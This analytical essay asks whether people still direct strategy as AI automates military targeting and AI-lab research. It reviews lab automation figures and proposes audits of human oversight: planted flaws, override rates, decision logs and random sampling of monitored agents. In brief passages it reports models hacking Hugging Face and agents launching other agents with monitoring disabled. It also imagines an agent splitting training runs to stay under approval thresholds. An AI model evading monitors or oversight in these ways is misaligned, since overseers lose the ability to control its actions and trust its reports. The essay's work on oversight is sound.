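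Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that confining AI to tactical decisions will do little to contain its strategic effects. His title refers to the American air force officer John Boyd, who described fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Johnson's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Tactical decisions invariably have strategic effects.
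2. An army might hope to let machines predict while people judge, but the line between the two blurs. The machine selects what people see, people under pressure defer to it, and each side fears that the other will act first.
3. The strategic effects of machine-supported tactics therefore reach the top even if no machine works there.

Johnson expects trouble from both ends of the hierarchy. Junior officers, already described as strategic corporals, may alter their software in ways that conflict with political aims. Senior officers may become "tactical generals" who watch every engagement and interfere, he writes in a summary for CSIS. Boyd thought that the quick rhythm of the lower levels had to fit within the slower rhythm of the higher ones. At the average pace of the Iran campaign, forces would strike about 2,400 targets between weekly cabinet meetings.

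Some of Johnson's case is dated. He relied on the poor performance of systems trained on fixed data in new situations, and armies have since added language models that suggest courses of action. But his argument about containment doesn't depend on the machines being weak, because officers would probably defer more to better ones.

His claim that people defer to machines needs more evidence than he gives. Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested it in an experiment and found that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. The gap was largest when many civilians might die, and it disappeared when participants got more detail. They found no automation bias. Shereshevsky warns that this is one study with clear limitations, and participants in an experiment don't face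 hundreds of real targets a day. The result still counts against the assumption that human approval always becomes a formality.

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, approach the question through economics. Prediction fills in missing information, while judgement decides what outcomes are worth. The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* gives their example: a machine may forecast rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth carrying an umbrella. When bread gets cheaper, people want more butter, and so cheap prediction should make human judgement more valuable. How far machines can take over depends on the task:

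| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear judgement | Machines do well, as in logistics | Automation is risky, as with targeting errors |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

The Minab strike fits the upper-right cell. Nobody disputed that a primary school was off limits, but the data about the building were wrong.

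In Goldfarb and Lindsay's theory, if commanders can specify their judgement in advance, one decision can cover many cases and power gathers at the top, as the proposal intends. If they can't, people at every level have to keep making judgements, even about politics. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect most war to be like this, partly because a clever enemy will change the problem. He may poison the data, adopt tactics the system has never seen, or present targets that are morally harder to attack. They think such wars could drag on without a decisive result. The enemy's adaptation is therefore another possible route to attrition.

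The argument's weak point is its assumption that armies will use more human judgement because it has become more valuable. They could instead make do with less. CSIS cites an assessment of American exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. The staff no longer needed for targeting might move to work that requires judgement, or the army might do without them. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) themselves warn in *Prediction and Judgment* that good data and clear judgement may be missing in war.

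Johnson agrees with Goldfarb and Lindsay on more than their arguments suggest. All three think that AI makes people more important and expect it to blur the line between political ends and military means. They disagree less with each other than with anyone who thinks that keeping people at the top is enough. Annett and Giordano instead want human command at every level. Designers would build in the basic limits, commanders would set the bounds of each mission, and supervisors in the field could halt the system. This answers Johnson better than dividing control between people and machines by level, but it gives up much of the speed that made the machines attractive.

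### Evidence that would separate these views

The most useful evidence would come from an army's own records. These would need to show the score, expected civilian deaths, review time and result for every nomination, and the date of each change to the rules or the software. If strikes rose after a software update while aims, rules and forces stayed the same, the supply of targets was driving the campaign. If strikes changed mainly when ministers changed the aim or the ceiling on civilian deaths, the ministers were directing it. Cabinet minutes could also show whether leaders set that ceiling before they knew how many targets the system would produce, or raised it later to keep up the pace.

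Armies are unlikely to release such records soon, but they could run a wargame. Every team would have the same aim, to stop rocket fire, and enough aircraft for 100 strikes a day. Half the teams, chosen at random, would receive a list of 10 nominated targets each day, and the other half a list of 200. Halfway through, the rockets would stop, but nobody would order the teams to stop striking. If the teams with long lists kept striking for more days than the others, that would support the attrition claim. Comparing days would be fairer than comparing strikes, because teams with long lists could strike more targets on any one day.

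The organisers could also vary what people decide. Some teams would only set the aim and limits, while others would also review targets. The War College writers should expect the first kind of team to keep to the aim about as well as the second, and Johnson should expect it to do worse. To test Goldfarb and Lindsay's view, the organisers could have the enemy change tactics in half the games, where human judgement ought to make the most difference. Players would know that nobody was dying and might approve strikes they would refuse in a real war. A game could therefore show that a long list of targets can push a campaign toward attrition, but only the armies' records could show whether one did so in Gaza or Iran.

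## Judging who directs research in AI laboratories

AI companies publish more than armies do about how they divide work between people and machines. OpenAI and Anthropic both say people still set research priorities while AI agents do much of the rest. Most of their figures count the work agents do, so they don't show who chose it.

By November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Pistillo and colleagues. In OpenAI's research organisation, agents did 5.7 workdays of work for every human workday, or about 85 per cent of the total. Neither figure measures whether scientists or agents chose the projects.

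### What "AI leads" means

Anthropic's claim that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development bears more directly on who directs the research. The word "leads" comes from a scale in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI. The paper, whose title refers to an American database that breaks jobs into tasks, divides the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI had automated each one. The examples below are invented and follow a researcher who wants to filter bad text out of a model's training data.

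| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing | She writes and tests the filter herself |
| AL1, marginal | Helps now and then with lookups or polishing | It tidies her write-up |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task while a person mostly drives | It drafts some code and she reviews all of it |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | It builds the filter and runs the tests she lists |
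| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | She asks which of two filters is better, and approves its answer |
| AL5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | It finds the problem, builds a filter and puts it into use |

The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work had reached AL5. At AL4 a person still makes the request and approves the result, so a laboratory could have a high share of AI-led work while people still set the goals.

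Whether people still direct a laboratory's research depends on which tasks the AI leads. Epoch AI's list of tasks includes decisions, such as which experiment to run next and whether to commit a lot of computing power to a project. If the AI led one of those, it would make most of the choice and a person would approve it. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a total count of AI-led tasks can hide whole lines of research in which AI leads every task. Suppose a laboratory has 100 lines of research with ten equal tasks in each, and AI leads 260 of the 1,000 tasks. That could mean AI leads two or three tasks in every line, or every task in 26 lines, where people only made broad requests and approved the results.

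The 26 per cent is Anthropic's own figure. The company used its own models to rate internal records, including Slack messages. It acknowledges that there is no standard method for this and that using AI to judge AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The figure could be too high, since a model might overrate Claude's part, or too low, since people might write up an agent's work as their own. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". The change in the work may also have been less abrupt than the jump suggests. If a quarter of the work moved from AL3 to AL4, the average level would rise by only 0.25.

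### Who still decides

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research distinguish four functions that a single automation figure combines. Direction-setting means deciding which questions to investigate and which experiments to run. Authorisation means approving decisions with severe or hard-to-reverse effects. The table applies all four functions to the data filter.

| Function | Example | Who mostly did it in November 2026 |
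|---|---|---|
| Execution | Writing the filter and running the tests | AI agents |
| Review | Checking the code and the results | Other AI systems, with people seeing a small selection |
| Direction-setting | Studying training data instead of a new model design, then choosing experiments | People at the higher level, with agents proposing more of the experiments |
| Authorisation | Using the filter in a costly training run | Senior people |

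People therefore still make the decisions with the largest consequences. Pistillo and colleagues name chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees among those who make them. One example, mentioned in Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, is OpenAI's decision to pause some training after its models hacked the company Hugging Face. But it is unclear which decisions the companies would refuse to delegate no matter how capable their agents became. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions, but has not said which.

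In its report's summary, Apollo infers from the 26 per cent that companies are increasingly handing safety assessments and deployment decisions to agents. The definition of AL4 doesn't support that inference, and the body of the report describes decision-making as the least advanced part of the handover. Apollo tests AI systems for companies and recommends more outside assessment in the report, so it has some interest in the matter.

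Its definition of direction-setting also covers both choosing a question and choosing an experiment, which are rather different. For example, a scientist may decide to study training data, and an agent may then pick the next test. Most of the published evidence about machines' research judgement concerns the choice of experiments.

### Moments when a researcher took a wrong turn

Anthropic examined real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher pursued a direction that took the session off course for a while. It showed various models only the work up to each moment and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

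Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time. Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, did so 64 per cent of the time. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points.

Anthropic chose these moments because the person had gone wrong, and says itself that this was not a like-for-like comparison of human and machine judgement. As a check, it ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. There the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If p is the share of moments at which researchers go wrong, and every moment is of one kind or the other, the judge would prefer the model in this share of cases:

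64% × p + 20% × (1 − p)

This reaches 50 per cent when p is about 68 per cent. On these figures, researchers would have to go wrong at about two moments in three before it made sense to follow the model every time. The calculation is rough, partly because the 20 per cent figure covers several models, not just Mythos Preview.

The judge also had evidence that the researcher's step had led to trouble, but nobody had tried the model's step, and almost any alternative can look good beside a known mistake. This casts more doubt on the 64 per cent than on the improvement over older models, which had the same advantage. The test also covered only one step. The researchers in these sessions eventually got back on track, and a model that suggests a good next step may be worse at noticing when its own idea has failed.

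### Ninety-seven per cent of a gap that people defined

In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents had to choose many steps in a row. They worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers set a floor, which was how well the weak supervisor did alone, and a ceiling, which was how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. They scored each method by how much of the gap it closed:

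share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In roughly a week, two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. The agents recovered 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, the humans would have scored 64.6 and the agents 79.4. The agents had far more working time, since two people working 40-hour weeks would have put in 80 hours, but the agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves.

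People chose the problem and wrote the scoring. Anthropic describes setting the direction as "the only meaningful role a human played". That role mattered because the scoring determined what the 97 per cent meant. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents had come close to the maximum score without fully solving the underlying problem, much as the shop's software can raise revenue while driving away regular customers. Someone still had to decide whether to refine the method, change the score or drop the question.

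### Experts against models on fixed problems

The first study compared models with people at their worst moments, and the second compared them with only two people. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) made a more careful comparison. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and it tests the last two.

The study used eight research problems, which ranged from choosing training data to protecting models against hostile prompts. A human expert or an AI model acted as the researcher and described each experiment in words. A separate AI agent, the same one in every run, wrote the code and reported back, so that programming skill would not decide the result. Each run had 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI. At least two of 24 experts tried each problem, and the best expert attempt became the standard for comparison.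 Twenty models tried the problems, usually six times each.

Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time each researcher needed:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time, for the same score

A model that needs 20 hours to match what an expert reached in 40 has a multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts', ignoring computing time, doubled only about every 15 months and did not accelerate. The recent gains therefore came mostly from reaching a good answer sooner.

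Another part of the study tested something closer to choosing a goal. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring, so the models had to work out what would count as progress. The multiplier for Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Chance could explain either fall, since there were only four problems. The experts in the comparison had also known the scoring. Both models usually built their own tests. Opus 4.5 mostly took its test cases from its own training data, and the results often predicted the real score poorly.

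The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment. A laboratory that relied on it could spend weeks building on a gain that was only luck.

Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI system to compare 540 final submissions by models with published work, and found no invented component in any submission. The experts' submissions contained no inventions either, so the result doesn't show that people invent while machines recombine. Problems that fit into 40 hours on one chip may not need inventions.

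*TasteVal* does not test whether a model would pick problems worth solving, because the researchers supplied every problem. Jaffe and Sherburn say their trend may overstate progress if that ability improves more slowly. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) includes a related benchmark of 502 questions drawn from records of past work. In each question, a model has to pick the better direction before seeing the outcome. A model trained on a stronger model's reasoning got better at such questions, even on tasks it had not seen. So companies can probably train this kind of judgement, at least where past results show which choice was better. Choices between whole research programmes leave few such records, because a laboratory seldom finds out what the programme it rejected would have produced.

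### Whether a chain of next steps is a direction

Anthropic describes daily research work as largely a chain of decisions about what to do next. If so, whoever makes those decisions might also end up choosing the direction of the research, much as Intel left the memory chip business through monthly allocations of factory space.

Suppose an engineer asks an agent why a training run keeps crashing. The agent traces the crashes to some corrupted text and builds a filter to remove it. The filter turns out to improve the model slightly, so the agent proposes a larger test, and then a better filter. Each step is sensible, and the engineer approves them all. Two months later the team is working on training data and has not begun the safety study it had planned for the spring, although nobody compared the two projects.

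The agent set a direction here because its steps could change the question. If the engineer had asked only for the cause of the crash and stopped there, the agent could have taken a hundred steps without affecting what the team studied. The number of steps matters less than whether somebody has fixed where the work ends. In Anthropic's supervision project and in *TasteVal*, people fixed the question at the start, so neither could show an agent changing it.

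Computing power sets another limit, since an agent can pursue a new question only as far as the computing it is given allows. How a laboratory divides its computing is therefore better evidence of its direction than how much code its agents write. According to Anthropic figures reported by Mint, safety work received about 6 per cent of the computing used for AI research and development in a sample week in July 2026, and about 12 per cent of the part that AI drove. If the AI-driven part grew to cover everything and kept the same mix, safety's share would double without anyone having decided that it should. Safety's share could also fall without anyone deciding it. The figures cover only one week, and computing is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on people than on computing.

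### Whether most progress is incremental

Anthropic argues that paradigm-shifting ideas, such as the Transformer design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and machines are now very good at that. Anthropic is answering the objection that this skill matters little while people choose the problems, because that choice matters most.

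This argument is strong on speed but less convincing on direction, because the same cycle of testing and fixing can make a model better at finding security flaws or better at refusing to exploit them. If people in a laboratory made only that choice, they would still have kept something important, even if machines did all the work that followed. Anthropic's experience suggests that such choices are becoming more valuable. The company says that working with capable models has produced far more ideas and projects than it can pursue, so somebody has to turn most of them down.

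But the incremental view also gives reason to doubt that people are in charge. If the next problem is usually whatever broke last time, most of the agenda comes from the process, and people approve it. They may approve it readily when agents have written the list, because analysts in the trial described earlier sided with their agent's assigned preference 86 per cent of the time.

Competition would push companies to hand over the remaining choices too. Let h be the share of a project's time that people spend setting direction, and s the factor by which machines speed up everything else. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, gives the overall gain:

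speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

Anthropic describes direction-setting as a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share is 5 per cent and machines do the rest ten times faster, the project goes about seven times faster, and direction-setting takes up 34 per cent of the new total time. Even with infinitely fast machines, the project could go at most 20 times faster unless people also set direction faster. A manager looking for the next improvement would find that deciding what the project is for was its slowest part.

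### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has done the most extensive outside check so far. It examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. thezvi quotes it at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty.

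Anthropic told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people and not through fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised the findings in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This fits the claim that people still direct the work, but the evidence is indirect, because METR set out to measure how fast research was going and why, and people who use AI as an assistant may also take its advice about what to study.

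Staff impressions don't help much. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest internal model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to verify, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and found that it understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

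METR's assessment covered only Anthropic. OpenAI's statement that people choose the aims of its research comes from its own September report on research acceleration. Its November report gave agents' success rates for the kinds of task on Epoch AI's list, but no automation levels, so there is no OpenAI figure to compare with Anthropic's 26 per cent. OpenAI also says it is making strong progress toward an AI researcher that could advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Such a system might well propose research priorities, and the company would have a commercial reason to take those proposals seriously.

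Faster research weakens human direction even if AI agents never choose which problems to study, because more work is done between reviews. If the pace of research doubled, a team that sets its priorities every quarter would have to meet about every six and a half weeks to keep the same amount of work between reviews, and it would have half as long to interpret the latest results.

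## Testing whether people still set the strategy

A laboratory can report that AI leads a quarter of its research, and an army can report that an officer approved every strike, without showing whose strategy the decisions followed. A principal can learn more by testing whether she still sets the strategy, or by asking an auditor to test it. She needs to check the three conditions for keeping strategy: that she influences the decisions, that she understands enough to choose well, and that she can notice when the decisions depart from her strategy. No single test covers all three, and any test can give a misleading result.

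### Changing a goal and watching the decisions

The most direct test is to change a goal and measure whether the system's decisions change, and how soon. This checks for tracking, a condition that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed in 2018 for autonomous weapons. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises it as the condition that the system's behaviour should respond to the human's reasons.

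Suppose the shop's regulars pay 3 per cent more than other customers. The owner tells the software to charge everyone the same, but only for a random 1,000 of her 2,000 products. Before starting, she writes down that the gap on those products should close within a day. If the gap varies by about 4 percentage points from product to product, the typical random error in comparing the two halves is:

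4 × √(2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.18 percentage points

A fall from 3 per cent to zero would therefore stand out. The result would be bad if the gap stayed or took three weeks to close, because the software would meanwhile make about 3 million decisions on those products under a goal she had dropped.

The test is too easy if the software would have made the change anyway. Software built to raise revenue will follow an instruction that raises revenue, so she should sometimes ask for something that lowers it. The test can also understate her control, because decisions that already met the new goal need not change. A good result shows only that the setting works, and she may still not understand its other effects.

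An army can test a new goal by replaying old data, since it can't try the goal out on only part of a war. It could give a copy of its targeting system last month's intelligence with a lower ceiling on civilian deaths, and count how many target nominations disappear. The replay would leave out the officers, who might interpret the new ceiling in their own way. A laboratory could announce that safety research should get a larger share of its computing, start with a few teams, and check a month later whether their use of computing had changed.

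### Working out the policy from the decisions

An auditor can also infer the weights or thresholds behind a sample of decisions. Suppose the owner's stated policy is to offer a regular customer a discount if she loses no more than 50p of profit for each percentage point it adds to the customer's chance of returning. The auditor finds 300 cases in which the software could have offered a discount, 50 from each cost band.

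| Cost per percentage point | Discounts her policy requires | Discounts offered |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10p | 50 | 47 |
| 10p to 20p | 50 | 41 |
| 20p to 30p | 50 | 9 |
| 30p to 40p | 50 | 3 |
| 40p to 50p | 50 | 2 |
| Over 50p | 0 | 0 |

The software switches from mostly offering discounts to mostly refusing them at about 20p. Turning a customer who would never return into one who certainly will is worth £50 under the owner's stated policy, but the software acts as if it were worth £20.

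The auditor chose equal numbers from each band because a purely random sample might contain few close cases. If every discount in the sample cost either less than 10p or more than 50p, a threshold of 20p and one of 50p would fit the decisions equally well. If there are too few real close cases, the auditor can invent pairs of cases that differ in only one way. The same method could estimate the score at which a platform removes posts, or the number of civilian deaths that commanders accept in practice.

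This test can lead an auditor to the wrong explanation for withheld discounts. For example, the software might withhold discounts on products that are running out, and those products might also be expensive to discount. An auditor who left stock levels out of the analysis would mistake sensible stock control for a low weight on customer loyalty. The software may also produce the estimates of how likely customers are to return, so the auditor should compare them with how many did return.

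The owner should decide some of the same cases herself before she sees the results. If her decisions also switch at about 20p, the software may be following her real priorities, and she should rewrite the stated policy.

### Asking the principal to predict

Someone who understands a system should be able to predict roughly what it will do. Before each review, the owner could look at 20 cases and write down how likely she thinks the software is to offer a discount in each. She could also forecast a few overall figures, such as the average margin and the share of regulars who return, giving a range that she is 90 per cent sure contains each figure.

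A common way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average of the squared errors:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Suppose the owner gives a 90 per cent chance of a discount in each of ten cases, and the software offers a discount in six. Her score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33, which is worse than if she had said 50 per cent every time. If she forecasts three totals a month for a year, about 32 of the 36 should fall within her ranges, and if only 20 do, she knows the system less well than she thinks.

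In a quiet year, though, she could predict the totals well by repeating last month's figures. She should therefore compare her errors with those from that method, and make some forecasts just after changing a goal, when last month's figures help least. She may also predict badly because the software has information she lacks, such as a competitor's new prices. That advantage is a good reason to use software, so the test should exclude it by giving her the same facts when she forecasts single cases. Her remaining errors are then more likely to concern how the software makes trade-offs, which is what she needs to understand.

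### Planting flawed proposals

Pistillo and colleagues cite two precedents for testing people who review AI agents' work by planting known cases in it. The Transportation Security Administration, which screens passengers at American airports, adds images of fake weapons to its screeners' live X-ray pictures and measures how often the screeners spot them. American clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the tester knows but has not disclosed, alongside samples from real patients.

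In the shop, a colleague could slip 40 plans that break the owner's strategy in among the software's real plans over several months, and keep any she approved from reaching customers. If the owner rejected 30 of them, her detection rate would be 75 per cent, with a margin of error from about 60 to 86 per cent. The colleague should also count how many sound plans the owner rejects, since a person who rejects everything will catch every planted plan.

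Larger organisations have several layers of review, and a flaw must get through each layer before a person can catch it:

share caught by people = share flagged × share passed on × share recognised

If monitoring software flags 90 per cent of planted flaws, automatic filters pass half of those to human reviewers, and the reviewers recognise 75 per cent of what they see, the reviewers catch only about 34 per cent of the planted flaws. Testing the reviewers alone would give 75 per cent, which would make human oversight look much more reliable than it is.

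Even the combined figure is probably too high. Pistillo and colleagues point out that human reviewers, like AI models, behave differently when they suspect a test. Testers can also plant only the flaws that someone has thought of. Whether a suitcase contains a weapon has a right answer, but a pricing plan can be technically excellent and still pursue the wrong goal. Some of the planted plans should therefore have the wrong goal as their only flaw, such as one that raises margins by charging regular customers more.

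### What a low override rate means

Many systems already record how often people reject a machine's proposals. This override rate is close to useless on its own, because it doesn't show how many flawed proposals people approved. If a reviewer rejects 10 of 1,000 proposals, she may have caught 10 of 11 flawed ones, or only 10 of 100.

Mitchell and colleagues give reasons to suspect that a low rejection rate reflects inattention. People who repeatedly approve an agent's requests so that it can continue may develop "approval fatigue" and stop looking closely. Experienced developers may assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passed its tests. A high rejection rate is also ambiguous, because the system may be poor, the reviewer may be fussy, or the principal may have changed her mind without updating the instructions.

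A seeded test makes the override rate much more informative. If people rarely reject sound proposals:

share of proposals that are flawed ≈ override rate / detection rate

Suppose people override 1 per cent of proposals, and real flaws are about as hard to spot as planted ones. If people catch 91 per cent of planted flaws, then about 1.1 per cent of proposals are flawed. If they catch only 10 per cent, then 10 per cent of proposals are flawed.

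The same problem arises when a machine does the rejecting. Mint reported that in August 2026 Anthropic's online monitor, which checks agents' actions before they happen, blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or roughly 21,000 in total. The figure doesn't show whether the agents rarely misbehaved or the monitor failed to detect most misbehavior.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring how well people detect problems, how good their interventions are, how long they take, how hard they have to work, and whether the situation recovers. It also points out that an agent asking permission after an irreversible action is only notifying people. An auditor should therefore leave such approvals out of the override rate, because the reviewer had nothing left to override.

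### A log of decisions reserved for people

A principal can list decisions that only a person may make and log every case in which a machine made one anyway. The shop owner might reserve new supplier contracts, and a laboratory might reserve large training runs. Even one entry is a bad result, and so is an approval dated after the action it covers. An auditor should also look for decisions split up to avoid the list. If people must approve any training run costing more than $1 million, an agent could start twelve at $90,000 each and none would appear in the log.

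An empty log is weak evidence that no machine overstepped, because the fault that let a machine overstep may also have stopped the logging. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting meant for internal use switched off both the filters and the logging. Reviewers later had to search the raw transcripts to find the affected conversations. Pistillo and colleagues also report that OpenAI's agents have launched other agents with monitoring disabled.

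Incidents can also go unnoticed when nobody reads the records. The Office of Rep. Casar, an American congressman, wrote to Anthropic about real-world incidents during the company's cybersecurity evaluations, noting that the earliest happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

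An auditor should start from results and work backwards. For every supplier the shop paid, or every large computing bill, she could ask who authorised it and when. This misses decisions that left no bill, so she also needs to check a random sample of ordinary work.

### How many random cases an auditor needs

The formula for the chance of at least one rare event, 1 − (1 − p)^n, also applies to random sampling. Here p is the share of decisions that depart from the strategy, and n is the number of cases the auditor checks. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one departure, the auditor must check about 3 / p cases. The table shows how long this takes at 50 cases a week.

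| Rate of departures | Random cases needed | Time at 50 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 6 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 60 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 11 and a half years |

The number of cases needed hardly depends on how many decisions the system makes, so 3,000 random cases are as informative about 100 million decisions as about 2 million. It does depend on the share of departures the reviewer recognises. If she recognises only half of those she sees, she needs 6,000 cases, or 120 weeks. A seeded test can help to estimate that share. Even if 50 random cases contain no departures, the true rate could still easily be 5 per cent.

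People at Anthropic review about 50 transcripts of agents' work each week, chosen by priority rather than at random. According to Business Today, a monitoring system that runs after the agents have done the work flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. Mint reports that these get further automated review and only the highest-priority cases go to people. Pistillo and colleagues, citing the company's August risk report, add that AI also summarises the cases during this process. They estimate that the agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people read about one in every one to two million. At OpenAI, by their reading of its reports, between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 internal coding sessions were sent for review.

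Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the oversight of agents as one of three things the public should be able to track. The published figures show how much the company monitors and how often its monitors raise a flag, but not how many departures the monitors miss. Sixty weeks of flagged transcripts would not give the 95 per cent assurance in the table, because they would leave out every departure the monitors missed.

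Choosing flagged cases still makes sense for catching rare, serious misconduct. If one action in ten million could cause a crisis, an auditor would need to review about 30 million random cases to have a good chance of seeing such an action. Random cases are better for finding common departures that no one thought to flag, such as agents slowly shifting a project toward work that is easier to score.

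Anthropic could staff both kinds of review. If each transcript took 15 minutes to read, 3,000 would take 750 hours, or less than four weeks for five people. Finishing in one month would also be better than spreading the work over 60 weeks, because the company would probably replace its models several times in that period and the sample would describe none of them well. Long transcripts could take hours each, and the reader would have to know what the project was for.

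### Two proposed sets of measures

Two groups have proposed measures for AI laboratories, where these questions are most pressing. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists 14, covering how much of the research AI does, how fast AI is progressing, and the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight the work needs and the oversight it gets. Apollo Research's narrower proposal, by Pistillo and colleagues, concentrates on human reviewers and on who makes decisions. The table compares the parts that concern strategy.

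| Subject | Chan and colleagues | Pistillo and colleagues | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | Tell an AI to sabotage research in a closed test environment, and count what the company catches | Plant flaws across agents' activity, and count what gets past both monitors and people | Apollo has tested AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI; no published test of human reviewers |
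| Major decisions | Survey staff about AI's part in each one | List those reserved for people, and plant flawed proposals among them | Still unclear which decisions companies would reserve |
| Defects | Measure the share of AI's work with defects, by how closely people reviewed it | No separate measure | Companies would first have to label and track AI's work |
| Delay | Record how long defects take to surface | Time each step from action to flag, review and repair | Companies have published some times |
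| Oversteps | Count attempts to subvert research, and rate their severity | Describe each reserved decision that an agent made | Companies have published individual incidents |

The biggest difference concerns major decisions. Chan and colleagues would ask staff whether AI drafted the options or whether they adopted its recommendations with little change. They acknowledge that staff may understate AI's part to protect their reputations. Staff may also not know how much AI contributed, like most of the analysts in the trial with hidden leanings. Planting flawed proposals avoids this problem because it measures what people do.

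Chan and colleagues have the better answer to the sampling problem, which is to check random subsets of AI's work for defects and record how closely people had reviewed each piece. If reviewed work had as many defects as unreviewed work, the reviews might be achieving little, or they might be good but the company might be sending its riskiest work to human reviewers. Chan and colleagues expect this measure to take more effort than the other oversight measures they recommend to companies, partly because people can disagree about what counts as a defect in a research paper.

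Pistillo and colleagues focus more on delay. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. They also consider an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At 50 reviews a week, clearing them would take almost two years, although a company would presumably work faster in an emergency.

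The lack of published tests of human reviewers is the most important gap. Anthropic has said it did not extensively evaluate its summaries and human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. Neither set of measures includes changing a goal to see whether decisions change too, estimating a policy from decisions, or asking leaders to predict what their systems will do. A company could therefore do well on both sets without its leaders knowing whether their choice of goals affected its systems' decisions.

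### Who should run the tests

The principal has to take part in some of these tests, because only she can say which goals she cares about and make the forecasts. Someone else should plant the flawed proposals, since she would recognise her own. The software supplier should not choose the sample. An AI auditor built on the same model as the agent may miss the same problems. For a small shop, an accountant who visits twice a year could probably do most of this.

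To test this, a laboratory needs outsiders with extensive access. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures like those Anthropic has published. Evaluators with that access could also plant flaws and draw random samples without telling the reviewers.

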